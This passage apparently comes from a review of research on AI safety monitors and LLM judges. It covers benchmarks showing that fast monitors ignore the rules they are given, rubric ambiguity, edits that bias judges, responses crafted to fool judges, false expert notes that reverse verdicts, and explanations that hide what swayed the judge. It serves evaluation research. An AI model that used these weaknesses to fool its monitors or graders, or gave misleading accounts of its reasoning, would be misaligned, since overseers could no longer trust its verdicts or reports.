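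With the whole policy removed, all three monitors passed nearly everything, and F1 fell below 6%. So DynaGuard often flags a conversation when given a dozen rules that don't apply, but rarely when given none. Perhaps any list of rules prompts it to check for harm.

The third probe shuffled the rules on another collection, GuardSet-X. The verdict stayed the same for 80% of examples with Qwen3-4B, 89% with the same model when thinking was enabled, and 87% with DynaGuard-8B. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while another monitor, GuardReasoner-3B, improved from 60.7% to 67.1%. The standard deviations, such as 40 points for Qwen3-4B, add no information beyond the averages, because any yes-or-no measure that averages 79.6% has a standard deviation of √(0.796 × 0.204) = 0.40. The paper nevertheless treats their large size as further evidence of arbitrary verdicts.

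### Replacing the rule with a permissive one

The paper's own monitor, LPG, was meant to fix these failures. Almost every example it was trained on has a different list of rules, and it has to name the rules behind each "unsafe" verdict. When the researchers shuffled DynaBench's rules and deleted some of the violated ones, LPG's accuracy fell by 1.7 points, compared with 12.3 for DynaGuard-4B.

Sadhu and colleagues then tested LPG itself on 182 cases it had flagged. Deleting the governing rule changed 44.5% of the verdicts to safe, but replacing it with a permissive counterpart changed only 7.1%. Shuffling the rules changed about 7.5% of verdicts, so reversing the governing rule had no more effect than reordering the rules.

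Making a rule permissive worked less well than deleting it, probably because LPG looks for a rule on the same topic as the case. A permissive version keeps the topic and most of the words, so it still matches. LPG also cited the position of the governing rule correctly 91% to 95% of the time, which fits this explanation, since it found the right rule but didn't act on what the rule said.

*Jev-Guard* (2026), a paper on a fast monitor for the actions of AI agents, reports a similar small case. An agent asked to keep analytics data for 90 days, the longest the policy allowed. When the researchers changed the limit to 30 days, the monitor still chose "policy compliant". This error was too lenient, so the problem isn't only a bias toward finding harm.

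Sadhu and colleagues call this failure "rule blindness" and report it for every fast monitor they tested. The term covers both Llama Guard 3, which never receives the rule, and LPG, which does. They acknowledge that Llama Guard 3's failure is a limit of its design. "Blindness" is also a strong word for a monitor that changed 44.5% of its verdicts when the rule was removed, though it better describes the results of the permissive swap.

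One proposed remedy for weak benchmarks is to test each of two rules on each of two scenarios. In a hypothetical example, one rule requires deleting records within 90 days and the other requires keeping them for at least a year.

| Scenario | Rule: delete within 90 days | Rule: keep for at least a year |
|---|---|---|
| Company deletes records after 30 days | Compliant | Violation |
| Company keeps records for 400 days | Violation | Compliant |

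The benchmark pairs scenarios with rules so that each scenario violates half of its rules and each rule is violated by half of its scenarios. A monitor that looks only at the scenario or only at the rule therefore scores 50%. All the fast monitors failed to apply the rule they were given, but monitors that reasoned step by step did apply it.

### The same image under several policies

PolicyShiftBench, introduced in *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), applies a similar idea to images on a larger scale. It contains 265 images and 28 policies in seven categories, such as nudity, violence and privacy. Each prompt includes one policy from every category, and the monitor should block the image if any of the seven forbids it. Each image appears under 7.55 combinations of policies on average, giving 2,000 test cases. All but three images should be blocked in some cases and passed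 in others.

Nobody labeled these cases one at a time. Three models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it contains a legible license plate, and the majority answer became an attribute of the image. (All three agreed on 97.5% of the attributes.) Software then applied the policies to the attributes. This makes every label traceable to a fact and a rule, and it keeps the annotating models' opinions about safety out of the answer key. The privacy policies, for example, give these results:

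| Image | Social media | Street view | Identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie | Pass | Block | Block |
| Car with a legible license plate | Pass | Block | Block |
| Passport | Block | Block | Pass |

The last column belongs to a service that accepts only identity documents and bank cards, so it blocks everything else, including landscapes.

The main measure is the Policy Shift Score (PSS). For each image and category, take all the pairs of cases whose correct verdicts differ. A pair counts only if the monitor gets both cases right, the same requirement as for the base and counterfactual criteria in Uyar's criterion families. The score for the image and category is

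correct pairs ÷ all pairs with different correct verdicts

and PSS is the average of these scores. Suppose a monitor blocks the passport under the social media policy and passes it under the other two. It has two of three verdicts right. The passport has two pairs, social media with identity checks and street view with identity checks, and the monitor gets only the first right, for a score of 50%.

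A monitor that always gives the same answer scores 0. One that ignores the policy and blocks at random with probability q gets both sides right with probability q(1 − q), which is 25% for a coin flip and less for any other q. A score below 25% usually means that the monitor gives the same answer about an image whichever policy it is given, not that it is less useful than random guessing.

| Monitor | Accuracy | F1 | PSS |
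|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2% | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1% | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74.2% | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but it almost never changed its verdict correctly. Half of the cases are violations, so a monitor that blocked every image would get an F1 of 66.7 and a PSS of 0.

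If the errors on the two sides of a pair were independent, PSS would be roughly the square of the accuracy. For GPT-5.4 that square is 46%, almost exactly its actual PSS. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it is 33%, well above the actual 18.8%, so Sonnet tended to get one side of a pair right and the other wrong. A monitor that often gave the same verdict under both policies would show this pattern.

The unusual policies were especially hard for small general models. The half of the benchmark with policies that PolicyShiftGuard never trained on has only one privacy policy, the one for identity checks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right in 4.7% of the privacy cases there, and the newer Qwen3.5-35B in 19.1%, even with thinking. Random guessing would have done much better. Both models seem to have applied the ordinary idea of privacy, which treats a passport as more harmful than a landscape.

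Visual errors could also lower the scores. A monitor that fails to detect a license plate will pass the car under every policy, and PSS can't distinguish this from ignoring the policy. Giving the monitor the attributes as text would separate the two. People who took the test got 89% of the individual verdicts right, which would give a PSS of about 79% if their errors were independent, so the task and its labels aren't perfectly clear either.

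### Training on boundary pairs

PolicyShiftGuard, the best performer in the table, is a Qwen2.5-VL model that Song and colleagues trained in two stages. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on 3,000 cases, with the policies in random order and under random names so that the model couldn't rely on either. The second used 1,908 boundary pairs. Both cases in a pair show the same image, but one has a policy that blocks it and the other a policy that permits it. Write s for the model's score for answering "block". The training adds a penalty of

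max(0, m − [ s(under the blocking policy) − s(under the permissive policy) ])

where m is the margin by which the first score should exceed the second. With a margin of 1 and scores of 2.0 and 1.8, the penalty is 0.8. A model that ignores the policy gives both cases the same score and always pays the full margin, however good it is at recognizing nudity or weapons.

Song and colleagues describe these pairs as essential. Their own comparisons support a more modest conclusion.

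| PSS | Policies seen in the first stage | New policies |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 3B, after first stage | 76.2 | 52.2 |
| 3B, after boundary pairs | 79.0 | 50.5 |
| 7B, before training | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| 7B, after first stage | 83.1 | 57.5 |
| 7B, after boundary pairs | 73.8 | 70.4 |

Most of the improvement came in the first stage. Boundary pairs barely changed the 3B model's scores, while they lowered the 7B model's score on familiar policies by nine points and raised it on new ones by thirteen. A 7B model that went through the first stage without the random order and names scored 67.2 on new policies, only three points below the final model. Within the second stage, leaving out the pair penalty lowered the 7B model's F1 from 76.9 to 59.2. Still, a few thousand examples whose labels depend on the policy may be enough to get a small model to use it.

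Developers of other monitors use the same principle. *SingGuard* (2026) describes editing a rule, for instance by adding an exemption, and recomputing the label from the edited text. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does the same with records of AI agents, changing either the policy or what the agent did. Its 8B monitor named exactly the right set of violated rules in 77.1% of cases from the paper's own test set.

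It is uncertain how well this skill transfers to other material. Feng and colleagues' 4B monitor was 89.3% accurate on its own test set and 71.8% on DynaBench. DynaGuard-8B was 80.1% accurate on DynaBench and 64.1% on Feng and colleagues' test set. Each monitor did better on the kind of data it was trained on. Differences in policy don't explain all of the drop in accuracy, because agent records also differ from conversations in many other ways. Still, a high score on a benchmark that resembles a monitor's training data is weak evidence that the monitor will apply someone else's policy correctly.

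### Naming every violated rule

SafePyramid asks for more than a yes or no. In this benchmark, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, give a monitor a conversation and a policy and ask for the numbers of all the rules that the chatbot violated. There are 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty:

- L0: about 16 rules that the monitor can check independently.
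- L1: about 29 rules, some of which alter others. In one example, a user who mentions a research project triggers a requirement for written consent, so an earlier rule that the chatbot would have satisfied now counts as violated.
- L2: about 33 rules with the same kinds of dependencies, expressed in invented concepts that the policy itself defines.

A model can fail on PolicyShiftBench because it already has a view of what privacy means. L2 uses invented concepts, so the model has to learn what the terms mean from the policy, and its failures there reflect its reading ability more than prior bias.

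These are the shares of cases in which the monitor named exactly the right set.

| Monitor | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Zhang and colleagues name GPT-5.5 as the best model overall, using a measure that gives credit for near misses. When only exact set matches counted, Claude Opus 4.7 did better than GPT-5.5 at L0 and L2.

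The exact-set measure is very strict. A monitor that finds six of seven violated rules gets the same zero as one that finds none, and so does a monitor that finds all seven and adds an eighth. To see how many individual verdicts were wrong, we can use the benchmark's disagreement rate, which is

D = rules wrongly named or missed ÷ rules that were named, violated or both

If G is the average number of violated rules, the number of mistakes per case lies between D × G (all misses) and D × G / (1 − D) (all false alarms). For GPT-5.5, this gives:

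| Level | Violated rules per case | Disagreement | Mistakes per case | Share of all rules judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 5.5 | 10.3% | 0.6 | 3.5–3.9% |
| L1 | 6.3 | 15.3% | 1.0–1.1 | 3.4–4.0% |
| L2 | 6.8 | 30.8% | 2.1–3.0 | 6.3–9.2% |

GPT-5.5 judged about 96% of the rules correctly at both L0 and L1. The fall from 54.0% to 35.3% can be explained entirely by the larger number of rules to get right, although this comparison slightly favors L1, because a smaller share of its rules are violated and "not violated" is a safer guess. At L2 the error rate per rule roughly doubled, which is a real loss of ability. Whether 12.9% is alarming depends on the use. Two or three mistakes in 33 are acceptable for deciding whether a conversation needs review, but not for telling a user which rules they broke.

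At L2, GPT-5.5 sometimes identified the right problem but listed the rule that imposes an extra condition instead of the rule that was violated because of that condition. The measure counts this as both a false alarm and a miss. Other errors were misreadings, in which GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim the chatbot had quoted or denied as one the chatbot endorsed.

The answer key may also contain errors. Models wrote the conversations and policies, other models voted on the labels, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the resulting labels more than 90% of the time. If even 1% of the labels were wrong, and the errors were independent, only about 72% (0.99³³) of the L2 answer keys would be completely right. Nobody has measured how well people do on the task. The scores also leave out refusals, which made up 7.9% of GPT-5.5's responses, even though a monitor that refuses to answer has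 failed to enforce the policy.

For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the collapse at L1 seems to come from handling the whole policy at once. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied the other rules that affect it, the model's exact-set score at L1 rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. This resembles the inconsistency that Liao and colleagues found with 57 rules, but part of the gain comes from the one-rule format, which spares the monitor from having to find the relevant exceptions. At L2 the same change raised its score only to 8.0%, and GPT-5.5's fell slightly, to 12.1%. Splitting up the policy evidently doesn't help much when the difficulty lies in the concepts.

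SafePyramid results for models newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 don't seem to have appeared yet, so the benchmark may understate what the best monitors of late 2026 can do. Some evidence suggests that more capable systems would score higher. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest tested setting to the highest made little difference at L0 but cut its disagreement rate at L2 by 15.7 points. On a sample of 900 cases, running Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a program that lets it work through a task in steps, raised its exact-set score at L1 from 33.3% to 41.1%. At L2 the score rose by only one point, to 20.4%.

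## When is the wording of the rubric to blame?

The hardest policies in SafePyramid define their invented terms, but most rubrics use ordinary words and define few of them, so two careful readers can reach opposite verdicts while both follow the rubric. Suppose the fever advice ended with "See a doctor if she gets worse." One reader might say the response now explains when to take the child to a doctor, because it gives a condition. Another might say it doesn't, because the parent still doesn't know which symptoms to watch for.

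To find out whether the judge or the wording is at fault, an evaluator can write each reading as a separate criterion: "mentions any circumstance in which to see a doctor" and "names a specific symptom or temperature at which to see a doctor". The amended advice meets only the first, so a judge that answers "yes" and then "no" can follow the rubric once it is clear. If the judge gives the same answer to both, better wording won't help.

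This works only if someone has noticed both readings. Comparing the verdicts of several competent people and several models can bring them to light.

| People who know the subject | LLM judges | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | One judge differs | That judge |
| Agree | Most judges differ | The judges, or wording that relies on knowledge only the people share |
| Split | Split | The rubric |
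| Split | Agree | The rubric, which the judges all happen to read the same way |

Human raters can also disagree because one of them was careless, so it helps to have them grade the item again and point to the words that decided their grade. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* recommends separating the items on which human raters were unanimous from the rest before interpreting a judge's errors. It also says that describing a top score in absolute terms, such as "Entirely accurate", may cause trouble. One judge seldom gave a top factuality score worded this way, although human raters often did. In five other cases, all five judges gave a top coherence score that was also worded in absolute terms, where the human label was one level lower. Nobody has tested whether softer wording would close these gaps.

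### When people split and models agree

The last row of the table is about a mock Thai bar examination. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compares how three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers. All of them worked from the same question, model answer and official grading regulation. Under the regulation, an answer with the right conclusion earns at most 1 mark out of 10 if its reasoning is "unusable" and 7 or 8 if its reasoning is "good".

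The examiners agreed well on two of the three questions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). On the third question, alpha was −0.34. Three answers to that question reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority without citing the provision that decides the case. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 marks, and the third gave them 1 or 2. The regulation doesn't specify how serious that omission is.

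The models mostly agreed. On those three answers, 22 of the 26 gave average marks between 5 and 8, in or near the range of the two generous examiners. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, at 2.33, came close to the strict examiner. Someone who tested the regulation only on models would have concluded that it was clear.

The strict reading comes from one examiner and three answers, so this is evidence that models can miss an ambiguity, but not that they usually do. Teams usually choose the judge that agrees best with the average examiner, which means they also choose the majority's reading of the unclear passage, probably without knowing that there was another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues more generally that an ambiguous criterion can have several correct ratings, and that forcing them into a single label affects which judge looks best.

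### Fifty-six rules and five readers

In the Princeton study *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) looked for unclear rules among 56 principles that Anthropic had published for its model Claude. They rewrote each principle as a requirement beginning "Your response must" and drew 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then decided, without explaining their decisions, whether the chatbot's response complied. The models judged 1,000 of the scenarios against every rule and all 5,000 against the five most disputed rules.

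For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. A rule can meet this threshold even when each model usually follows the common reading. If each of the five models independently departs from that reading 13% of the time, all five agree in only 0.87⁵ = 50% of scenarios.

On the worst rules, though, the panel disagreed strongly. One rule requires a response to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and protection against discrimination, and the panel was unanimous on only 6% of scenarios. The average entropy, the same measure of ambiguity that RuleForge uses, was 0.81 bits. A five-judge panel has an entropy of 0.72 bits when it splits four to one and 0.97 when it splits three to two, so the panel must have split three to two in about half of all scenarios.

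Much of this probably comes from cases where the rule doesn't apply. Read literally, a reply that repairs a spreadsheet formula doesn't "clearly recognize" a right to equality. A sensible reader would say the rule is irrelevant there, but the models could answer only "yes" or "no". The rewriting made this worse. Under Anthropic's original rules, a model chooses whichever of two responses *better* supports some value, which is easier to do with spreadsheet replies. The study is therefore good evidence about the 56 rewritten rules and weaker evidence about the originals.

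### Fixing the reading

He and colleagues tried two remedies, both borrowed from law. The first keeps the rule's wording but tells every judge how to interpret it. They adapted twelve strategies from principles courts use to interpret statutes, such as using the ordinary meaning of the words, considering the rule's purpose, or treating any list in the rule as complete. The table shows the average entropy among the five models for the five most disputed rules, whose wording I have shortened.

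| Rule | No strategy | Literal | By purpose | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize equality and protection against discrimination | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Minimize unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
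| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Most strategies helped, but none was best for every rule, and considerable disagreement remained even with the best one. Without a specified strategy, all five models' verdicts matched the purposive reading more often than the literal one when the two led to opposite verdicts, although a few rules showed the reverse.

### Rewriting the rule

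The second remedy changes the text. Here a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, applied each rule under all twelve strategies, and a smaller model rewrote the rule to make the twelve verdicts agree. In one version, reinforcement learning trained the smaller model with

reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance)

where the edit distance, from 0 to 1, measures how far the new text departs from the old. These are the best revisions of the five rules tested, again shortened.

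| Original | Revision | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
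| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The drops are large, and most of the seven people who compared the texts found no substantial change of meaning in these revisions. But the first revision changes what a response has to do. A soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule, but it plainly satisfies the new one. Turning a duty to speak into a prohibition removes the dispute because nearly every response now passes. Low entropy therefore doesn't show that a rule is clear, since a rule that every response passes, or every response fails, also has an entropy of zero.

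The other version of the method, which prompted the smaller model with disputed examples, turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges could presumably agree on whether a response contains a song, but that would not show whether it followed the original rule.

### Does a clearer rubric bring judges closer to people?

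Agreement among twelve readings by one old model doesn't show that people would read the new rule the same way. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested this with five newer judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They split the rubrics of three datasets into 75 small criteria and found the ones the judges disagreed on most. Opus then rewrote 23 of these and, as a control, rewrote 23 other criteria in the same way.

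On the news summaries of SummEval, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the judges (alpha) by 0.069, from 0.577. The control rewrites produced almost none of this gain, so choosing the disputed criteria mattered. But the rewrites brought the judges no closer to the expert ratings, with rank correlation changing by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench and a set of conversations, the rewrites produced no clear gain in either kind of agreement.

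In Han and Kim's design, the experts rated the summaries under the old wording. If a rewrite settles a question that the experts had answered in different ways, a judge that follows it perfectly may agree with them no better than before. A fairer test would have people rate the same summaries again under the new rubric. Until someone does that, a rise in agreement among judges is evidence that they now share a reading, but only weak evidence that it is the intended one.

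### Choosing a reading without saying so

He and colleagues treat disagreement mainly as something to reduce. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, object that it may reflect several defensible positions. They use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model picks one of a word's legitimate meanings and bypasses the discussion through which people would normally decide. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books that depict "sex acts", as a state law required. Some passages in the Bible are borderline cases. A librarian who sees only a "yes" or "no" can't tell that the case was borderline or which meaning the model chose.

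Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from vagueness, which call for different treatment. A word is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, as "harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. It is vague if it has one meaning with an uncertain boundary, like "tall". A definition can remove the ambiguity in "harmful" by specifying emotional harm, but the judge still has to decide hard cases because no definition can set in advance exactly how much distress is enough.

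On this view, agreement among all the judges could be worse, because nobody would suspect that a choice had been made. The Thai examination supports that worry. Their main example, the disagreement over the rule about "humanity's benefit", is less convincing. They take it as a sign of reasonable moral disagreement, but many of the scenarios were probably ordinary requests to which the rule hardly applies.

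One moderation pipeline checks each case against several paraphrases of the policy and sends it to human policymakers if the verdicts differ. This uses a paraphrase test, normally meant to find weak spots in the judge, to find weak spots in the policy. A weakness in either could change the verdict, so a person still has to read the case before anyone rewrites the policy.

### Edits that pass the usual checks

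Clarifying a rubric can also make the judge less accurate. *When Rubrics Backfire* (2026) reports that rubric edits can look natural, preserve the criteria and pass benchmark checks, yet shift a judge's preferences in a consistent direction on the material it will grade. Accuracy on that material fell by up to 27.9%, and models trained on the judge's verdicts acquired the same shift. The 27.9% figure is a maximum and doesn't measure how often ordinary edits cause the problem.

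Whether to blame the rubric here depends on whether the edit changed its meaning. If the new wording means the same as the old, the judge is at fault, because its scores should not have changed. If the meaning shifted slightly, the judge may have followed the new rubric faithfully. Either way, a team can't rely on a benchmark score to approve a revised rubric for other material. Even if the benchmark includes the relevant material, a drop in performance there may be hard to see in the total score. If medical questions make up 5% of the benchmark, a 28-point drop on those questions lowers the total by only 1.4 points. The team therefore needs to collect human-labeled cases from its own domain and report the results on them separately after every edit, however minor.

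### Auditing the judge that a rubric produces

If a small edit can change a judge this much, it makes sense to test the rubric and the model together. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, treat the same model with two rubrics as two different judges. A rubric that asks for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may sound reasonable and still produce a judge that rewards a fluent reply promising a 60-day return window when the shop allows 30. They audit each judge in four respects:

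- Structure: whether each criterion covers one behavior, has a clear scope, contains no contradictions, and gives conditions that a judge can observe and apply.
- Reliability: whether different models agree, whether one model repeats its verdicts, and whether scores survive a paraphrase of the rubric.
- Preference fit: whether the rubric applies to the prompts it is meant for and helps the judge pick the answers that people preferred.
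- Robustness: how often a response can score well while defeating the purpose of a criterion.

For the last of these, one model writes responses designed to exploit a criterion, the judge scores them out of 10, and another model checks the high scorers without seeing their scores. Then

fool rate = confirmed exploits that scored 7 or more ÷ all attempts

Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from six methods, and none was best in every respect. Judges can evidently agree with each other while being fooled by the same trick, so agreement was a poor guide to robustness. The rubrics from AutoRule had an alpha of 0.51 and a fool rate of 50%, while those from Auto-Rubric had an alpha of only 0.32 but a fool rate of 30%.

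The paper offers two repairs. The first is to drop criteria, such as length, that separate good answers from bad ones no better than chance. This raised the judges' accuracy in predicting human preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%, but PReMISE's rubrics still only matched the best of the others. With Qwen3-32B, the smallest judge, the repaired rubric did worse than no rubric. The second repair is to rewrite criteria that attackers exploited, for instance by capping the score of a response that lacks something essential. The fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. The absolute rates are rough, because human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of a sample of the exploits that the checking model had identified.

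Preference fit, like any measure of agreement with people, can't show that a judge follows its rubric. It is also the wrong test for rubrics meant to override preferences, such as strict safety rules, and Roy and colleagues exclude such rubrics.

### Should a rubric leave anything to judgment?

The argument for leaving nothing open in a rubric is that the judge will decide whatever the rubric doesn't specify, such as what counts as explaining when to see a doctor, and a different judge may decide differently next month. American courts can strike down a law that is too vague to guide behavior, and He and colleagues suggest a similar test for AI rules. This argument for precision is strongest when verdicts are used directly for training, because no person will see the individual cases.

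The argument against exact wording is that it often measures the wrong thing. The criterion "States a temperature at which to see a doctor" would produce almost perfect agreement, but it would fail a reply that tells the parent to get help if the child has trouble breathing and pass one that gives a dangerously high temperature. Lawmakers leave some standards broad because they can't foresee every case. He and colleagues point out, however, that broad standards work in law because courts explain their readings and other courts can overturn them. An LLM judge that returns only "yes" offers neither safeguard.

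I think the second argument justifies keeping words like "harmful" or "alarming" in a rubric, but not letting a model decide how they apply without anyone checking. The rubric's author can usually remove ambiguity by choosing one meaning, and can narrow a vague boundary by giving examples from both sides of it. For the remaining cases, the judge needs a third verdict, "unclear", and someone has to read the cases that get it.

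## Do a judge's stated reasons show which criteria it used?

People reviewing a judge's unclear cases will probably start with its explanations, but an explanation can cite a criterion that didn't determine the verdict. Suppose a judge fails the fever advice and writes, "The response doesn't explain when to take the child to a doctor." This is true and repeats the criterion almost word for word. A judge that fails nearly every response could write the same sentence, because once the verdict is "no", the criterion is the obvious reason to give.

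An explanation can influence the verdict only if the judge writes it first. The fever prompt asks for "yes" or "no" first, so the explanation that follows can't affect the verdict. Even when the reasons come first, the model may already be likely to give one answer and produce reasons that fit it.

One way to expose an incomplete explanation is to add something to the prompt that changes the verdict, then check whether the explanation mentions it.

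### Labels that moved verdicts

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) added made-up labels to 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. Below each pair, the prompt gave a date or author for each text, for instance that Response 1 "was written recently (in 2025)" and Response 2 in 1950. The judge saw each pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time, and had to return its choice followed by a brief reason.

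GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when it was labeled new and 42% when it was labeled old. This 30-point shift means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed. The table gives the shift toward the first label in each row, in percentage points.

| Labels | GPT-4o, ELI5 | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini-2.5-Flash, ELI5 | Gemini-2.5-Flash, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
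| Human or unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human or LLM | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| LLM or unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Expert or unknown | 18 | – | – | – |

Not one explanation from either judge gave a label as a reason. They praised qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

The smallest shifts may be noise, since the study has no repeat runs for comparison. If only four verdicts changed, all four would move the same way by chance one time in eight. The largest shifts are much harder to explain as noise. Relying on a date can be reasonable, because the prompt told the judge to consider correctness, and a scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date. A brief reason also leaves little room for secondary factors. Still, GPT-4o's explanations gave no indication that the labels had affected nearly a third of its verdicts on ELI5.

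*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tests six judges and adds labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. Most judges still rarely mentioned the labels. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories shifted by 71 points toward the newer label, but it never mentioned the dates. On ELI5, however, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations. On stories, it did so in only 13%, although the education label shifted its choices by 74 points.

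Mentioning a label isn't good evidence that it mattered, either. Qwen3-235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 explanations, although exchanging those labels shifted its choices by only three points. (Changes in opposite directions could cancel out in that figure.)

Making the judge work through named criteria doesn't solve the problem, and can apparently give it more ways to justify a bad preference. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed five judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters two equivalent summaries, one of them padded with redundant text. With a plain prompt, the padding shifted verdicts toward the longer summary by 4 to 11 percentage points. When the prompt listed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the shift was 9 to 14 points, and more of the explanations described the padding as a merit. The study gives no confidence intervals,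 so the difference between the two prompts may be smaller than it looks.

### Newer judges

None of the six judges in the follow-up is a reasoning model, and nobody seems to have repeated the label test on current reasoning models. Authority labels still change verdicts in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), whose judges include GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other studies come closer to testing whether newer models acknowledge such influences.

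Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven models, some of them reasoning models, decide on job, loan and university applications. Each application came in two versions that differed in one attribute. The study reports an unstated bias if two conditions hold:

1. Among the pairs where the decision changed, significantly more changes went one way than the other.
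2. The model cited the attribute as a reason in at most 30% of those pairs.

Examining only the cases where the decision changed is better than counting mentions across all explanations. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application included a sentence saying that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in 12.4% of the changed decisions. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. The effect is much smaller than the labels' effects on GPT-4o, and deciding on a loan isn't the same as grading a text, but the explanations were incomplete in the same way.

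In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could run code and query databases to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Depending on the judge and dataset, the note reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it.

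Some correct verdicts would have changed if the judge were simply run again. The study compares one majority of three runs with another, and a judge that gets an item right in 80% of single runs gets the majority of three wrong about 10% of the time. This variation could explain much of the lowest rates, but not a rate of 40%.

Three models then compared each wrongly reversed verdict with the judge's original run. They classified 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's reversals and 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's as cases where the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. In one such case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly, then failed the agent's work. Opus 4.7 was also one of the three classifiers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

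### Comparing the judge's reasons with people's

If a verdict can be right for a bad reason, it makes sense to score the reason too. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, started from expert comparisons of two responses that included written reasons. GPT-5 split those reasons into separate points, and the researchers kept the cases with three to seven points. The judge had to list its own reasons, typically five, before giving a verdict, and another model matched the two lists. Each of the judge's reasons could match only one human reason. Then

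rationale consistency = average of (total match score ÷ number of human reasons)

In one case, a user wanted ads for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Response A broke the limit and left out the name, while response B kept to the limit and used the name but omitted the idea of playing in advance. The expert, o3 and o3-mini all preferred B. o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons, but o3-mini gave none of them. It praised B for the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length of any ad.

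Across the whole test, the two models chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4. This score makes the judges look worse than they are, because a judge allowed five reasons can match at most 71% of a list of seven, and it may also have a good reason that the expert left out. The study doesn't report how well a second expert would match the first.

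Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with the wrong stated reasons "deceptive alignment", though their measure can't detect intent to deceive or show what caused the verdict. A judge might list all the expert's reasons and still have chosen a response for its formatting.

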